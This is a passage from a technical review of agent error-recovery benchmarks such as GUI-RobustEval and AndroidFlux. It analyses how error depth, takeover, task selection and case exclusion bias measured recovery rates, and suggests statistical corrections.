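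For these models, reading the full record of the failed attempt apparently did more harm than good, even though the record contains exactly what the earlier agent changed. This fits the scikit-learn run studied by Shen and colleagues, in which the agent nearly always passed from a clean start but never when it could see its own earlier reasoning. However, gpt-4o-mini was much weaker than the models that took over, and its records may have contained little useful information. A record from a stronger agent might do less harm or even help.

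A strong model can at least sometimes make use of the record of a failed attempt. In *ReTerm* (2026), a training method for terminal agents, researchers restored a base model's failed attempts and had a stronger teacher model continue them. The teacher could see each attempt's history and that it had failed, but not which hidden tests it had failed. About 10,000 of the teacher's continuations passed quality filters and became training examples. That number doesn't give a recovery rate, because the filters removed an unknown share of the attempts.

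### Recovery after more steps on the wrong path

If an agent doesn't notice its mistake at once, it keeps working from a false premise. Bu and colleagues measured the cost of those extra steps in GUI-RobustEval by restoring failures at error depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Their 1,216 cases come from OSWorld's desktop tasks. They ran each agent three times with a limit of 50 steps, including the replayed ones. These are the results for seven of the 12 agents, in percent:

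| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Recognised the error on taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 58.8 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
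| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

All 12 agents recovered less often at depth 5 than at depth 0, with relative drops of 33% to 75%. (The paper reports a 53% drop for OpenCUA-32B, but its scores give 43%.) The first extra step reduced recovery the most for every agent. Qwen3-VL-Plus lost 9.0 percentage points between depths 0 and 1, then about 4.6 points per step up to depth 3 and 1.7 points per step after that. An agent that checks its work after every action should therefore benefit more than one that checks after every five.

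Bu and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the environment moves further from the goal and because the added history misleads the agent. Their experiment can't separate these effects, because each extra step changes both the environment and the history.

The scores at depth 0 are surprisingly high. Qwen3-VL-Plus passed 55.1% of these cases but only 35.2% of OSWorld tasks from a clean start, probably because the replayed steps, which included the experts' corrections, had already completed part of the task. The harvested tasks may also differ in difficulty from OSWorld as a whole. GUI-RobustEval has no restore point just before the root-cause error, so it can measure how recovery declines after the error but not how much the error itself lowered the pass rate.

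The last column of the table shows how often an agent recognised the error immediately after taking over. Another model judged this from the agent's written output. GPT 5.1 recognised about a third of the errors whether or not it worked with Jedi-7B, a model that converts its plans into actions at particular places on the screen. Yet working with Jedi-7B more than doubled GPT 5.1's success rate at every depth. GPT 5.1's low scores without Jedi-7B therefore probably come more from trouble operating the screen than from trouble noticing errors.

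GUI-Owl-7B's results don't fit Bu and colleagues' claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery. Its success rate averaged 15.7% across the four depths, but it recognised only 5.9% of errors. Even if it recovered from every error it recognised, about three fifths of its successes came without recognition. It may have recognised some errors later or corrected them without reporting them, and the measure would miss both.

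The authors disclose that they all work for Alibaba Cloud Computing, which developed the Qwen-VL models and RoTS. Qwen3-VL-Plus has the highest average recovery rate in the comparison, and RoTS-32B, which they trained on their own recovery data, has the highest among the open models. Like the conversion of the histories, this connection is a reason to rely more on the decline within each agent than on comparisons between agents, though it isn't evidence of bias.

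### The cost of the error and the cost of taking over

AndroidFlux does include the missing restore point. Lim and colleagues resumed agents just before and just after the first error, and also ran them from the start on the same tasks. The tasks come from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks.

The main results cover 20 agents. These are their scores on the 312 automatically labelled failures, in percent:

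| Agent | Clean start | Just before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 agents | 52.1 | 46.7 | 40.3 |
| MobileRun, using Gemini Flash 3.0 | 79.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 60.6 | 41.3 | 28.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7 | 40.4 | 27.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43.3 | 51.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.1 | 27.6 | 24.7 |

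The error lowered the average success rate by 6.4 points, and 19 of the 20 agents did worse after it. The drop was almost the same, at 6.2 points, on the 65 human-verified cases restored by replay. On those cases, 16 agents did worse, three did better and one was unchanged.

A six-point loss is smaller than one might expect from a step labelled as the first error. Many errors on a phone are easy to reverse, and some labels may mark harmless steps. An agent resumed just before the error can also make the same mistake again, which narrows the gap.

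Agents also scored 5.4 points lower on average when they started from the restore point just before the error than when they started clean. Several causes are possible. The agent has fewer steps left, and it must work from another agent's actions and a simplified account of them. Some runs probably also contained an earlier error that the automatic pipeline missed.

This loss was limited to the stronger agents. All five agents that passed fewer than 45% of clean starts did better from just before the error, while 14 of the other 15 did worse. Inherited progress seems to help agents that would struggle to get that far alone and to hinder those that would have chosen a better route. Chance explains some of the pattern, because an agent that was unlucky in its clean-start run will tend to improve on any second test.

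GUI-Owl-32B's score fell 19 points before the error and another 13 at the error. Someone comparing only its first and last scores would attribute the whole 32-point drop to poor recovery.

### Which changes in ranking are reliable?

The clearest reversal in ranking in AndroidFlux is between GUI-Owl-32B, a model trained to operate screens, and Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model. Of the 80 human-verified tasks, GUI-Owl-32B passed 43 from a clean start and Gemma passed 30. After the first error, GUI-Owl-32B passed 21 and Gemma passed 34.

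With 80 cases, a recovery rate of 40% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{80}} = 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could lie anywhere between about 29% and 51%. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of nearly 8 points if the results are independent, and a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. Because the agents face the same cases, the real uncertainty is usually somewhat smaller. If two agents get different results in 30% of cases, a gap of 12 points is enough.

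The gap between GUI-Owl-32B and Gemma is 16 points in each direction, so it passes either test. But this pair was chosen from some 30 agents because it is striking, and a few large reversals will occur by chance among that many. The larger set removes most of that doubt, because Gemma again recovered more often, by 44.6% to 28.2%. Its 312 cases come from only 104 tasks, so the standard error for a rate of 40% is between 2.8 points (if all the cases are independent) and 4.8 points (if cases from the same task always agree). A 16-point gap is large even if the standard error is 4.8 points.

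The reversal may not be due to the models alone. Gemma ran in a separate agent program called M3A, which could have helped it notice or correct errors. GUI-Owl-32B also supplied 11 of the 80 failures, so it had already failed some of the tasks.

Most smaller differences on the 80 cases are doubtful. Lim and colleagues argue that training a model to operate screens makes it more robust, and compare GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (40.0% after the error) with the general-purpose models Qwen3-VL-8B (28.8%), Qwen3-VL-32B (30.0%) and Gemini Flash 3.0 (27.5%). These gaps of 10 to 12.5 points can easily change when the test is repeated. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered in 17 to 24 of the 80 cases in each of four runs with the same settings.

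On the larger set, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B still recovered more often than Qwen3-VL-8B, by 44.2% to 29.5%. But it also led by 13.5 points from a clean start, so most of its advantage existed before any error. Four general-purpose models in the main comparison, including Gemma and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered more often on the 80 cases than all the specialised models listed beside them. The general-purpose models may well be larger, so this doesn't show that specialised training is useless, but the comparison can't show that specialised models are more robust in general either.

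An unusually low clean-start score can also create a false reversal. Qwen3.6-27B passed 14 of the 80 tasks from a clean start but 25 after the error. On all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, it passed 27.6% in Lim and colleagues' containers, while its developer reports 70.3%. Something in the set-up probably lowered the model's clean-start score, so its apparent gain after an error is poor evidence that it recovers unusually well.

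### Agent frameworks and explicit reasoning

Changing the software around a model can affect the recovery rate more than replacing the model does. Lim and colleagues ran Gemini Flash 3.0 in MobileRun, a framework that adds steps for reassessing the situation and changing the plan. Recovery on the 80 cases rose from 27.5% to 67.5%, and on the 312 cases from 39.7% to 67.0%.

However, MobileRun improved clean starts about as much as recovery, so the agent got much better overall, with no clear extra benefit for recovery. On the 80 tasks, the clean-start rate rose from 40.0% to 78.8%, a gain of 39 points, compared with 40 points in recovery. On the larger set, the gain was 34 points from clean starts and 27 in recovery.

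Other frameworks had more uneven effects. FinalRun, which adds knowledge of particular apps, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's clean-start rate on the larger set by 22 points but left its recovery rate almost unchanged at 39.1%. Mobile-Agent-v3-7B improved recovery more than clean starts. Its recovery rate was 18 points higher than that of GUI-Owl-7B, the model Lim and colleagues compare it with, while its clean-start rate was 6.7 points higher. FinalRun's app knowledge may help an agent plan a route from the home screen without helping it notice that it has left the route, but the frameworks differ in many other ways that could also explain these results.

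Lim and colleagues also compared versions of the same model with and without explicit reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking before it acts. They found that reasoning helped some models recover and hurt others. In their view, it helps only if the developer has used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach the model to reason about operating screens.

Their fuller results fit this explanation less well. For six models, they tested both versions from clean starts and after errors. The changes below are in percentage points on the 312 cases:

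| Model | Effect of reasoning from a clean start | Effect of reasoning after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −15.4 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −19.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −19.2 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +16.3 | +9.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | −11.5 | −4.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | +4.8 | +8.3 |

Reasoning helped Qwen3.8-27B, which Lim and colleagues class as a general-purpose model, but hurt GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which belongs to a family they describe as having specialised training. For each of the six models, reasoning either helped both from a clean start and after an error, or hurt in both cases. It therefore seems to affect how well a model operates a phone in general, rather than recovery in particular.

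The size of the gain from MobileRun also depends on the reasoning setting. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of the 80 cases with reasoning and 41.3% without it, so the gain is 40 percentage points compared with the run with reasoning, but 26 compared with the run without it.

### Going back or supplying the next action

After an agent makes a mistake, a developer can return it to the step before the error or leave the error in place and give the agent its next action. Lim and colleagues estimated the gain from each. The gain from rewinding is the success rate just before the error minus the rate just after it. To estimate the gain from supplying an action, they used actions from other agents' attempts to recover from the same state. This gain is the success rate after an action from an attempt that later succeeded, minus the rate after an action from one that later failed.

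They grouped the failures by the number of steps before the error and averaged the results for 18 agents:

| Steps before the error | Failures | Gain from rewinding, in points | Gain from the better action, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | 8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 7 or more | 96 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

Rewinding helped most after early errors, while supplying a better action helped only after later ones. Between the earliest group of errors and the latest, the supplied action gained 12.2 points relative to rewinding (95% interval 4.1 to 20.8). The shift was in the same direction for 17 of the 18 agents. Lim and colleagues' explanation is that an agent loses little by trying again near the start of a task, whereas an agent with a long history mainly needs the one action that lets it recover.

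The interval is for the shift between groups, but its width implies a standard error of about 3 points for the difference within a single group. Rewinding's lead of nearly 10 points after early errors is therefore fairly secure, but the supplied action's 2.4-point lead after late errors could be chance. Among the longest runs (17 steps or more), the shift was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 18.0.

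The two gains also have different baselines. The researchers compared rewinding with leaving the agent where it was, but they compared the better action with a worse one, so a gain of 5.9 points doesn't mean that supplying an action would raise the agent's own recovery rate by that much. An action from a successful attempt may also be wrong, since the other agent could have succeeded despite it. The researchers could measure the effect of supplied actions for only 196 of the 312 failures, so the two columns don't cover the same cases.

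Bang and colleagues looked more closely at how far back an agent should go. Most of their RETRACE study uses deliberate detours, but one preliminary experiment used real failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B, a model trained to operate computers. A language model marked the step where each run first went wrong. The researchers restarted EvoCUA-32B from the beginning, the step before the error, a random earlier step, or a step chosen by a language model. After dropping runs they could not replay, they had 83 failures and ran five continuations from each starting point.

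All three later starting points scored higher on Success@K than a full restart. The advantage was largest with few continuations and shrank with more, because some repeated restarts also succeed.

Resuming from even a random step before the error worked better than restarting from the beginning, so keeping some of the earlier progress seems to matter more than choosing the ideal step. The experiment covers only one model, and an automatic detector marked the errors. The resumed runs may also have been allowed more steps. If the limit of 50 applied only to new steps, an agent resumed from step 20 could take 70 in total.

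These results fit the pattern in AndroidFlux, where inherited progress helped the agents that did poorly from a clean start. Most of the stronger agents in AndroidFlux did worse from just before the error than from a clean start, but they were usually taking over another model's progress, while EvoCUA-32B continued its own. Bang and colleagues also chose tasks that EvoCUA-32B had already failed, and a restart is less likely to succeed on such tasks.

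These results are also consistent with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that restarting often beat continuing. Their agent would have continued from a point where its chances had already fallen, whereas EvoCUA-32B returned to a point before the error. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent should keep its sound early work if it can return to it, and restart if it could otherwise only continue from a bad position. The studies used different agents and tasks, and nobody has yet directly compared continuing, restarting and returning to a point before the error.

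### Is recovery a separate ability?

In these tests, agents that score well from a clean start also tend to recover well, but with many exceptions. For eight agents in GUI-RobustEval with a published OSWorld score, the rank correlation between that score and average recovery is 0.69. For the 20 agents in AndroidFlux, the correlation between clean-start and recovery scores on the larger set is 0.64.

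Measurement error explains only some of the exceptions. If the standard error in AndroidFlux is 5 points for clean-start scores and 3.5 for recovery scores, noise would reduce a perfect correlation to just under 0.9. The rest of the drop must come from real differences in how agents handle clean starts and recovery.

However, those differences may not be due to errors. In AndroidFlux, the agents that do well when they take over just before the error are nearly always the ones that do well when they take over just after it (the correlation between the two scores is 0.91). The shared cases and histories raise this figure somewhat, but it suggests that most of the change in ranking comes from taking over a task partway through. *Recovery-Bench* and GUI-RobustEval can't separate this effect from the effect of the error, because neither has a restore point just before the mistake.

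The best evidence for a specific weakness in recovery comes from the GUI-Owl models. In AndroidFlux, the first error lowered the scores of GUI-Owl-7B and GUI-Owl-32B by about 13 points each on the larger set, twice the average drop, and by at least as much on the human-verified cases. GUI-Owl-7B also recovered poorly in GUI-RobustEval. Its OSWorld score from a clean start is slightly higher than that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B (29.4% and 27.3%), but its average recovery rate is half as high (15.7% and 31.2%). Two teams found the same weakness using separate software and different tasks, so a fault in how one team converted the history is unlikely to explain it.

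Bang and colleagues suggest that training a model mainly on runs that go straight to success may weaken its ability to backtrack. They base this on tests with deliberate detours, after which EvoCUA-32B returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time unless told to. The same explanation could apply to the older GUI-Owl models, but no one has tested it by changing their training. The newer GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost only 5.5 points from the first error on the larger set, slightly less than average, so not all specialised models share the weakness.

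For a system that hands unfinished work from one agent to another, it makes little practical difference whether a low score comes from the error or from the takeover, because the second agent faces both. The difference matters more for an agent working alone, which has to deal with its own mistakes but never has to take over another agent's run. A low score in these tests may therefore exaggerate how badly it would recover in ordinary use.

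## How does the selection of tasks and errors bias the result?

A recovery rate is an average over the failures in the test set, and collecting failures from real runs doesn't sample them evenly. Hard tasks produce more failures than easy ones. Errors that the source model repairs tend to be left out, as do cases that the experimenter can't restore. These selection effects can change the recovery rate by as much as the differences between models that researchers want to measure.

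### Failures gather on hard tasks

Suppose a source model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, once each. It fails 10% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. The recovering model then rescues 60% of the failures on easy tasks and 20% of those on hard tasks. A stronger source model would fail only 2% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
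| Failures of the first source model | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Of these, rescued | 6 | 14 | 20 (25%) |
| Failures of the stronger source model | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Of these, rescued | 1.2 | 8 | 9.2 (22%) |

The recovering model scores 25% on the first set of harvested failures, but it would score 40% if easy and hard tasks had equal weight. It scores 22% on the stronger model's failures, although its ability to recover is unchanged.

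In general, let $f_i$ be the source model's failure rate on task $i$ and $r_i$ the recovery rate on failures from that task. The expected recovery rate on the harvest is

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i r_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \bar{r} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)}{\bar{f}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\bar{f}$ are plain averages over tasks. The covariance is negative when the tasks that the source model fails most are also the hardest to rescue. In the first harvest it is −0.06 and the average failure rate is 0.40, so the score falls 15 points below the equal-weight figure.

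Which figure is right depends on the question. A company that hands every failure of this source model to the recovering model can expect to rescue 25% of them. The 40% is the chance of rescuing a failure on a task picked at random, which is closer to what people mean when they call a model good at recovering.

The choice of weights can also change which model looks better. A second recovering model might rescue 40% of easy failures and 25% of hard ones. It would score 27% on the first harvest, ahead of the original model's 25%. With equal weights, it would score 32.5%, behind the original's 40%. Testing both models on the same cases doesn't remove this problem, because the harvest still determines how much the hard cases count.

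Real failures can be even more concentrated than in this example. The counts that Shen and colleagues report for their main agent on 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks show where its failures came from:

| Passes in 8 runs | Tasks | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 224 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 84 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 77 | 0 |

The 28 tasks that the agent never passed are 19% of the tasks but produced 59% of the 380 failures. A test set built from all 380 would mostly measure whether another model can solve tasks that the source model always fails. People may well give an agent mostly tasks that it can usually do, but the 93 tasks that the agent passed at least seven times produced only 16 failures.

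The researchers used only the 21 tasks in the middle row. This suited their aim of finding drops in the agent's chance of success, but a recovery rate calculated from only those tasks would leave out 78% of the agent's failures.

The tasks that fall in the range also differ between agents. The smaller Qwen agent had 44 tasks in the range, more than twice as many as the other agent. It always passed only 14 tasks and never passed 65, which account for about two thirds of its failures. Comparing the two agents' failures therefore partly means comparing two different sets of tasks.

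### How much of the fall comes from the tasks?

AndroidFlux makes it possible to separate the effect of choosing hard tasks from the effect of starting after an error. Lim and colleagues report each agent's score from a clean start on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, its clean-start score on the 80 tasks chosen for the human-verified set, and its score from the first error on those 80 tasks. Here are some of the results, in percent:

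| Agent | All 116 tasks, clean start | 80 chosen tasks, clean start | 80 chosen tasks, from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.3 | 41.3 | 28.8 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7 | 53.8 | 26.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.6 | 12.5 | 23.8 |
| Average of 32 agents | 51.4 | 40.4 | 32.7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B's recovery score is 25.6 points lower than its usual benchmark score. The chosen tasks are harder, which lowers the score by 13.1 points before any error is introduced. Taking over after the error lowers it by another 12.5 points. Across the 32 agents with all three scores (counting versions with and without reasoning separately), the average drop is 18.7 points, and the choice of tasks accounts for 11.0 of them.

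The selection method favored harder tasks. A task qualified if at least one of six source models made an error on it somewhere other than the first or last step. Four of the 36 excluded tasks had technical problems, but most were excluded because no source model made a usable error on them. The 32 agents passed the excluded tasks 76% of the time and the 80 selected tasks 40% of the time.

Collecting more failures reduces the problem. The automatically labelled set draws on 21 source models and covers 104 of the 116 tasks. But the 12 missing tasks are very easy. Half of the 26 agents with scores on both sets passed all 12, and the average pass rate on these tasks was about 90%.

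These figures suggest that the headline comparison for *Recovery-Bench* may be misleading, because Letta gives no clean-start score for the failed tasks alone. If the choice of tasks mattered as much there as in AndroidFlux, it would account for more than half of the fall from 26.3% to 11.2%, rather than difficulty recovering.

### Why some agents score higher after an error

Six of the 32 agents passed more of the 80 tasks when starting from the error than from a clean start, and four passed the same number. An agent that starts from the error inherits the progress made before it, which can make the task easier even though the error itself hardly could. For example, if the source model opened the right app, found the right form and filled in half of it before entering a wrong date, the recovering model only has to correct the date and finish the form.

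The best example is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which passed 10 of the 80 tasks from the start and 19 from the error. Two of the other five models are less convincing examples because their scores from the start look too low. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 48.3% of the 116 tasks in the researchers' ordinary emulator but 23.3% in the containers they used for these comparisons, and Qwen3.6-27B has a similar problem.

The difference between a clean start and a start from the error is therefore a net figure. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the 12.5-point drop is what the model lost to the error and the unfamiliar history, minus what it gained from the source model's progress. An agent whose score doesn't drop may still handle errors badly if it gains a lot from the inherited work. A baseline that starts just before the error avoids this problem because it includes the same progress.

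### Errors that agents correct themselves

Many harvests keep only failed runs, so they miss errors that the source model corrected on the way to success. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such corrections are. Two language models proposed labels for errors in existing runs, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as corrected once the record showed that the obstacle was gone, whether or not the agent finished the task.

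In 986 runs on OSWorld's desktop tasks, agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without outside help. In 273 runs on websites, they corrected 66 of 201 (32.8%). Among corrections with a measurable delay, half took at most two steps on the desktop and at most three on the web.

Suppose, for example, that half of an agent's errors are slips, which it corrects 90% of the time, and the other half are misdiagnoses, which it corrects 20% of the time. Overall, it corrects 55% of its errors. Suppose also that each run contains one error and fails if and only if the agent doesn't correct it. Out of 100 runs, an average of 45 will fail, 5 because of slips and 40 because of misdiagnoses. If the same agent resumes from each of these 45 errors, it will correct 4.5 slips and 8 misdiagnoses on average, for a score of 28%. This is about half its true correction rate because the test includes only errors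 that the agent failed to correct the first time.

Keeping only failed runs removes some corrected errors but not all. Duan and colleagues found that agents had corrected an average of 37.8% of the errors in failed runs, compared with 71.9% in successful ones. Even when an agent corrected every labelled error, it completed the task only 60.0% of the time. A set of failed runs can therefore contain errors that had little to do with the failure. Conversely, 20.6% of the runs in which the agent corrected nothing still passed.

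One remedy is to include errors from successful runs. AndroidFlux's 80 cases may already include some, because the selection rule required an error but not a failed task. GUI-RobustEval starts only from failed runs, so its scores are weak evidence of how often an agent recovers from its errors in ordinary work.

The desktop runs also show how the mix of tasks affects self-correction rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%. But the models made errors on different sets of tasks, and on the tasks where all three made errors, the rates were 64.4%, 52.7% and 43.8%. Kimi K2.5's gap to Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew from 5.0 to 11.7 points, while its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from 15.3 to 8.9. Comparing the models on shared tasks removes the advantage of making errors on easier tasks, although the errors themselves still differ.

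### Errors from which nobody recovers

An experimenter may want to remove cases that no agent could recover from, such as a run that has destroyed the only copy of a file. Lim and colleagues consider only recoverable first errors. This makes scores easier to interpret as skill, but also higher than they would be in real use. If one failure in five is irreversible and a model recovers from 40% of the rest, it recovers from 32% of all failures. The filter also removes the cases where the best response is to stop and tell the user about the damage.

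Judging recoverability by whether some agent has recovered is risky, because the test set then depends on which agents have been tried. If experimenters delete the cases that all current agents fail, a better agent can't stand out by recovering in those cases.

Such deletions can also create an apparent improvement. For example, Lim and colleagues' test of supplied actions required one action from a successful attempt to recover and one from a failed attempt for each case. In 13 of the 65 replayed cases, none of the 27 agents in the pool had recovered, so only 52 cases remained.

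The supplied actions made MobileRun, one of the 27, slightly worse on average in the 52 cases where the two conditions can be compared. It recovered in 78.9% of them after receiving an action, averaging over the two kinds of action, and in 80.8% by itself. The unaided rate reported for MobileRun is only 64.6% because it covers all 65 cases, but its 42 unaided successes must all lie among the 52. Comparing 78.9% with 64.6% would therefore wrongly suggest that the actions helped by 14 points.

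Removing cases that every agent fails keeps the agents in the same order but multiplies all their scores by the same factor, here 65/52, or 1.25. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate would rise from 24.6% to 30.8%, and MobileRun's lead over it would grow from 40 percentage points to 50. Neither the scores nor the gap could then be compared with results on the full set.

Keeping too many hopeless cases causes a different problem. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 12 failures from *Recovery-Bench* and tried three responses to each: retry, verify the current result, or replace the agent. They ran each response eight times per failure with each of three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), for 864 continuations in total. They then used some of the continuations to pick the best response and others to test the choice. When they picked using one continuation of each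 response, the chosen responses succeeded 1.4% of the time for Luna, 4.5% for Terra and 8.3% for Sol.

These rates are low partly because the cases were hard and partly because the model failed to follow the test's protocol in 487 of the 864 continuations. Only 364 continuations reached the checker. The experiment still shows how a test can look reliable when almost every continuation fails. For Luna, two separate sets of continuations agreed on the best response in 85.4% of comparisons, but in every such case all three responses had failed in both sets and so tied for best.

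Any report that gives only the winner has this problem. Suppose two responses succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and we run each once. The first wins outright with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$ and the second with probability $p_2(1-p_1)$. Success rates of 90% and 80% make these probabilities 0.18 and 0.08, and so do rates of 20% and 10%. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of repeated runs, so we can't tell a good pair from a bad one by recording only which response was ahead. They recommend also reporting the overall success rate and the share of comparisons in which everything failed.

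### Cases that are hard to restore or hard to find

Dropping cases that cannot be replayed biases the result if those cases are easier or harder than the rest, and otherwise only makes it less precise. In AndroidFlux, 15 cases would not replay, so Lim and colleagues rebuilt them and tested agents on them from snapshots. All 16 agents in the paper's main comparison recovered more often in these cases than in the 65 replayed ones, with average recovery rates of 56.3% and 35.8%. Leaving out the snapshot cases would have lowered the overall average from 39.6% to 35.8%.

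Six models tested four times each all showed the same difference, so it isn't a fluke of single runs. It is weaker evidence about failures that can't be replayed in general, because all 16 agents faced the same 15 cases, and a few easy ones would have raised every agent's score. Reconstructing the cases by hand might also have made them easier.

Shen and colleagues ran no continuations from the lost cases in the coding study, so nobody knows whether those cases were easier. The losses did raise the share of runs that had used all 100 steps, from 31% (20 of the 64 failures chosen for replay) to 38% (18 of the 47 that remained). The researchers had too few spare failures to restore the original mix.

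Choosing a greater error depth also removes cases, because a run can be restored five steps after the root cause only if it lasted at least that long. Bu and colleagues' GUI-RobustEval has 1,216 cases at four depths, which would fit 304 failures each restored at every depth. If so, the comparison between depths uses the same failures, but the set leaves out any run that ended fewer than five steps after the root cause, such as one where the agent made a mistake and submitted at once.

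Automatic labelling favours errors that are easy to see. The pipeline for AndroidFlux's larger set found 70.1% of the labelled errors made by the weak model Qwen3-VL-2B but only 37.8% of those made by Mobile-Agent-v3-32B. Lim and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker models making more obvious errors.

The two sets also contain different mixes of errors. Stagnation, in which the agent repeats an action that has already failed, makes up 22.5% of the human-verified cases and 47.1% of the automatically labelled ones. Part of this gap comes from using different source models, but there is also a gap within a single model. Human reviewers labelled 4 of 22 Gemini Flash errors as stagnation, while the pipeline labelled 55 of 72. The pipeline may find repeated actions more easily than other errors, or it may apply the label more freely. Either way, a recovery rate on the automatically labelled set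 gives more weight to repetition than one on the human-verified set.

### Correcting for the selection

The most useful correction is a clean-start score on exactly the tasks in the test. It takes one ordinary run per task, and AndroidFlux shows how much it can change the interpretation of the results. Like the other controls, this baseline requires new runs.

The result of a paired comparison applies only to the kind of failure tested, even when the paired runs start from identical failed states. Zhuang and colleagues found a 22-point gain from rewinding in runs that had ended in repeated failed submissions. The gain could be much smaller after a single wrong click.

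Limiting the number of cases per task stops a few hard tasks from supplying most of the cases. If the source model in the opening example attempted every task eight times, it would fail at least once on about 57 of the easy tasks and all 100 of the hard ones. The recovery rate would still be 25% if every failure were used, but about 35% with one failure per task, much closer to the equal-weight figure of 40%. The limit would change nothing if each task were attempted only once, because no task could have more than one failure.

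The same problem arises within a run when an agent makes a long string of errors. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, normally counts every failed action equally. As a check, it also counts only the first failed action in each run, and the agents recovered from 76.2% of these. The paper concludes that the weighting has little effect on its recovery rate.

Reporting results separately for easy and hard tasks lets readers apply their own weights. The experimenter should define the groups using runs that play no other part in the analysis. Lim and colleagues checked their comparison of rewinding and supplied actions in four difficulty groups, which they formed from the agents' average success after the error. The shift between early and late errors went the same way in all four groups. But success after the error is also used to calculate the gain from rewinding,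 so a case that agents failed through bad luck will land in a harder group and make rewinding look more helpful there. Grouping cases by clean-start scores from separate runs would avoid this.

Reporting results separately for each group also shows whether a conclusion depends on one group. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the best measured point would raise the success rate by 13 percentage points on the affected tasks. When they excluded runs that had used all their steps, the estimate was 17 points.

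Reweighting combines the groups into one score. If the source model fails a task with probability $f_i$, giving each of its failures a weight of $1/f_i$ makes every task count equally on average. In the example, an easy failure gets a weight of 10 and a hard one about 1.43. The weighted rate is

$$\frac{6 \times 10 + 14 \times 1.43}{10 \times 10 + 70 \times 1.43} = 40\%.$$

The correction makes the score less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine half of it. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each case. The 80 cases are equivalent to about 35 equally weighted ones. For the stronger source model, two easy failures carry half the total weight, and the 42 cases are equivalent to about 8. The failure rates are also uncertain, and estimating them for groups of tasks is safer than relying on eight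 runs of each task.

Weighting can't account for tasks that the source model never failed. For Shen and colleagues' main agent, this excludes 77 of 150 tasks. The experimenter can run the agent more often on those tasks or collect failures from other models. Otherwise, the recovery rate doesn't cover them, and the results should list the missing tasks.

*GTAGym* (2026), a test for agents that play video games, is a good example of how to report results. It states how many of its 150 tasks led to a first error of each kind, and separately how often the agents recovered from those errors. Across all models and kinds of error, they recovered in 179 of 565 cases (31.7%). Readers need both figures because a recovery rate can fall while a system improves. In the opening example, replacing the source model with the stronger one lowers the recovery rate from 25% to 22%, but it also reduces the number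 of tasks still unsolved after the handover from 60 to about 33.

An account of the exclusions should follow the cases from the first run to the final set. For Shen and colleagues' main agent, it looks like this:

| Stage | Runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean starts | 1,200 | 150 |
| Failed runs | 380 | 73 |
| Failed runs on tasks passed 2 to 6 times | 84 | 21 |
| Chosen for replay, at most three per task, including replacements | 64 | 21 |
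| Replayed correctly | 47 | 18 |

The final set contains 12% of the failures and covers 12% of the original tasks. Three of the 21 tasks dropped out at the last stage because none of their chosen runs replayed.

When exclusions make the recovery rate uncertain, the experimenter can calculate its limits by assuming first that the model would have failed every missing case, and then that it would have passed every one. If AndroidFlux had reported only its 65 replayed cases, their average recovery rate of 35.8% would have given limits of 29% and 48% for the full 80. The actual rate for all 80 was 39.6%, which is within those limits. The limits are wide, but unlike an ordinary confidence interval, they allow for the missing cases being easier or harder than the rest.

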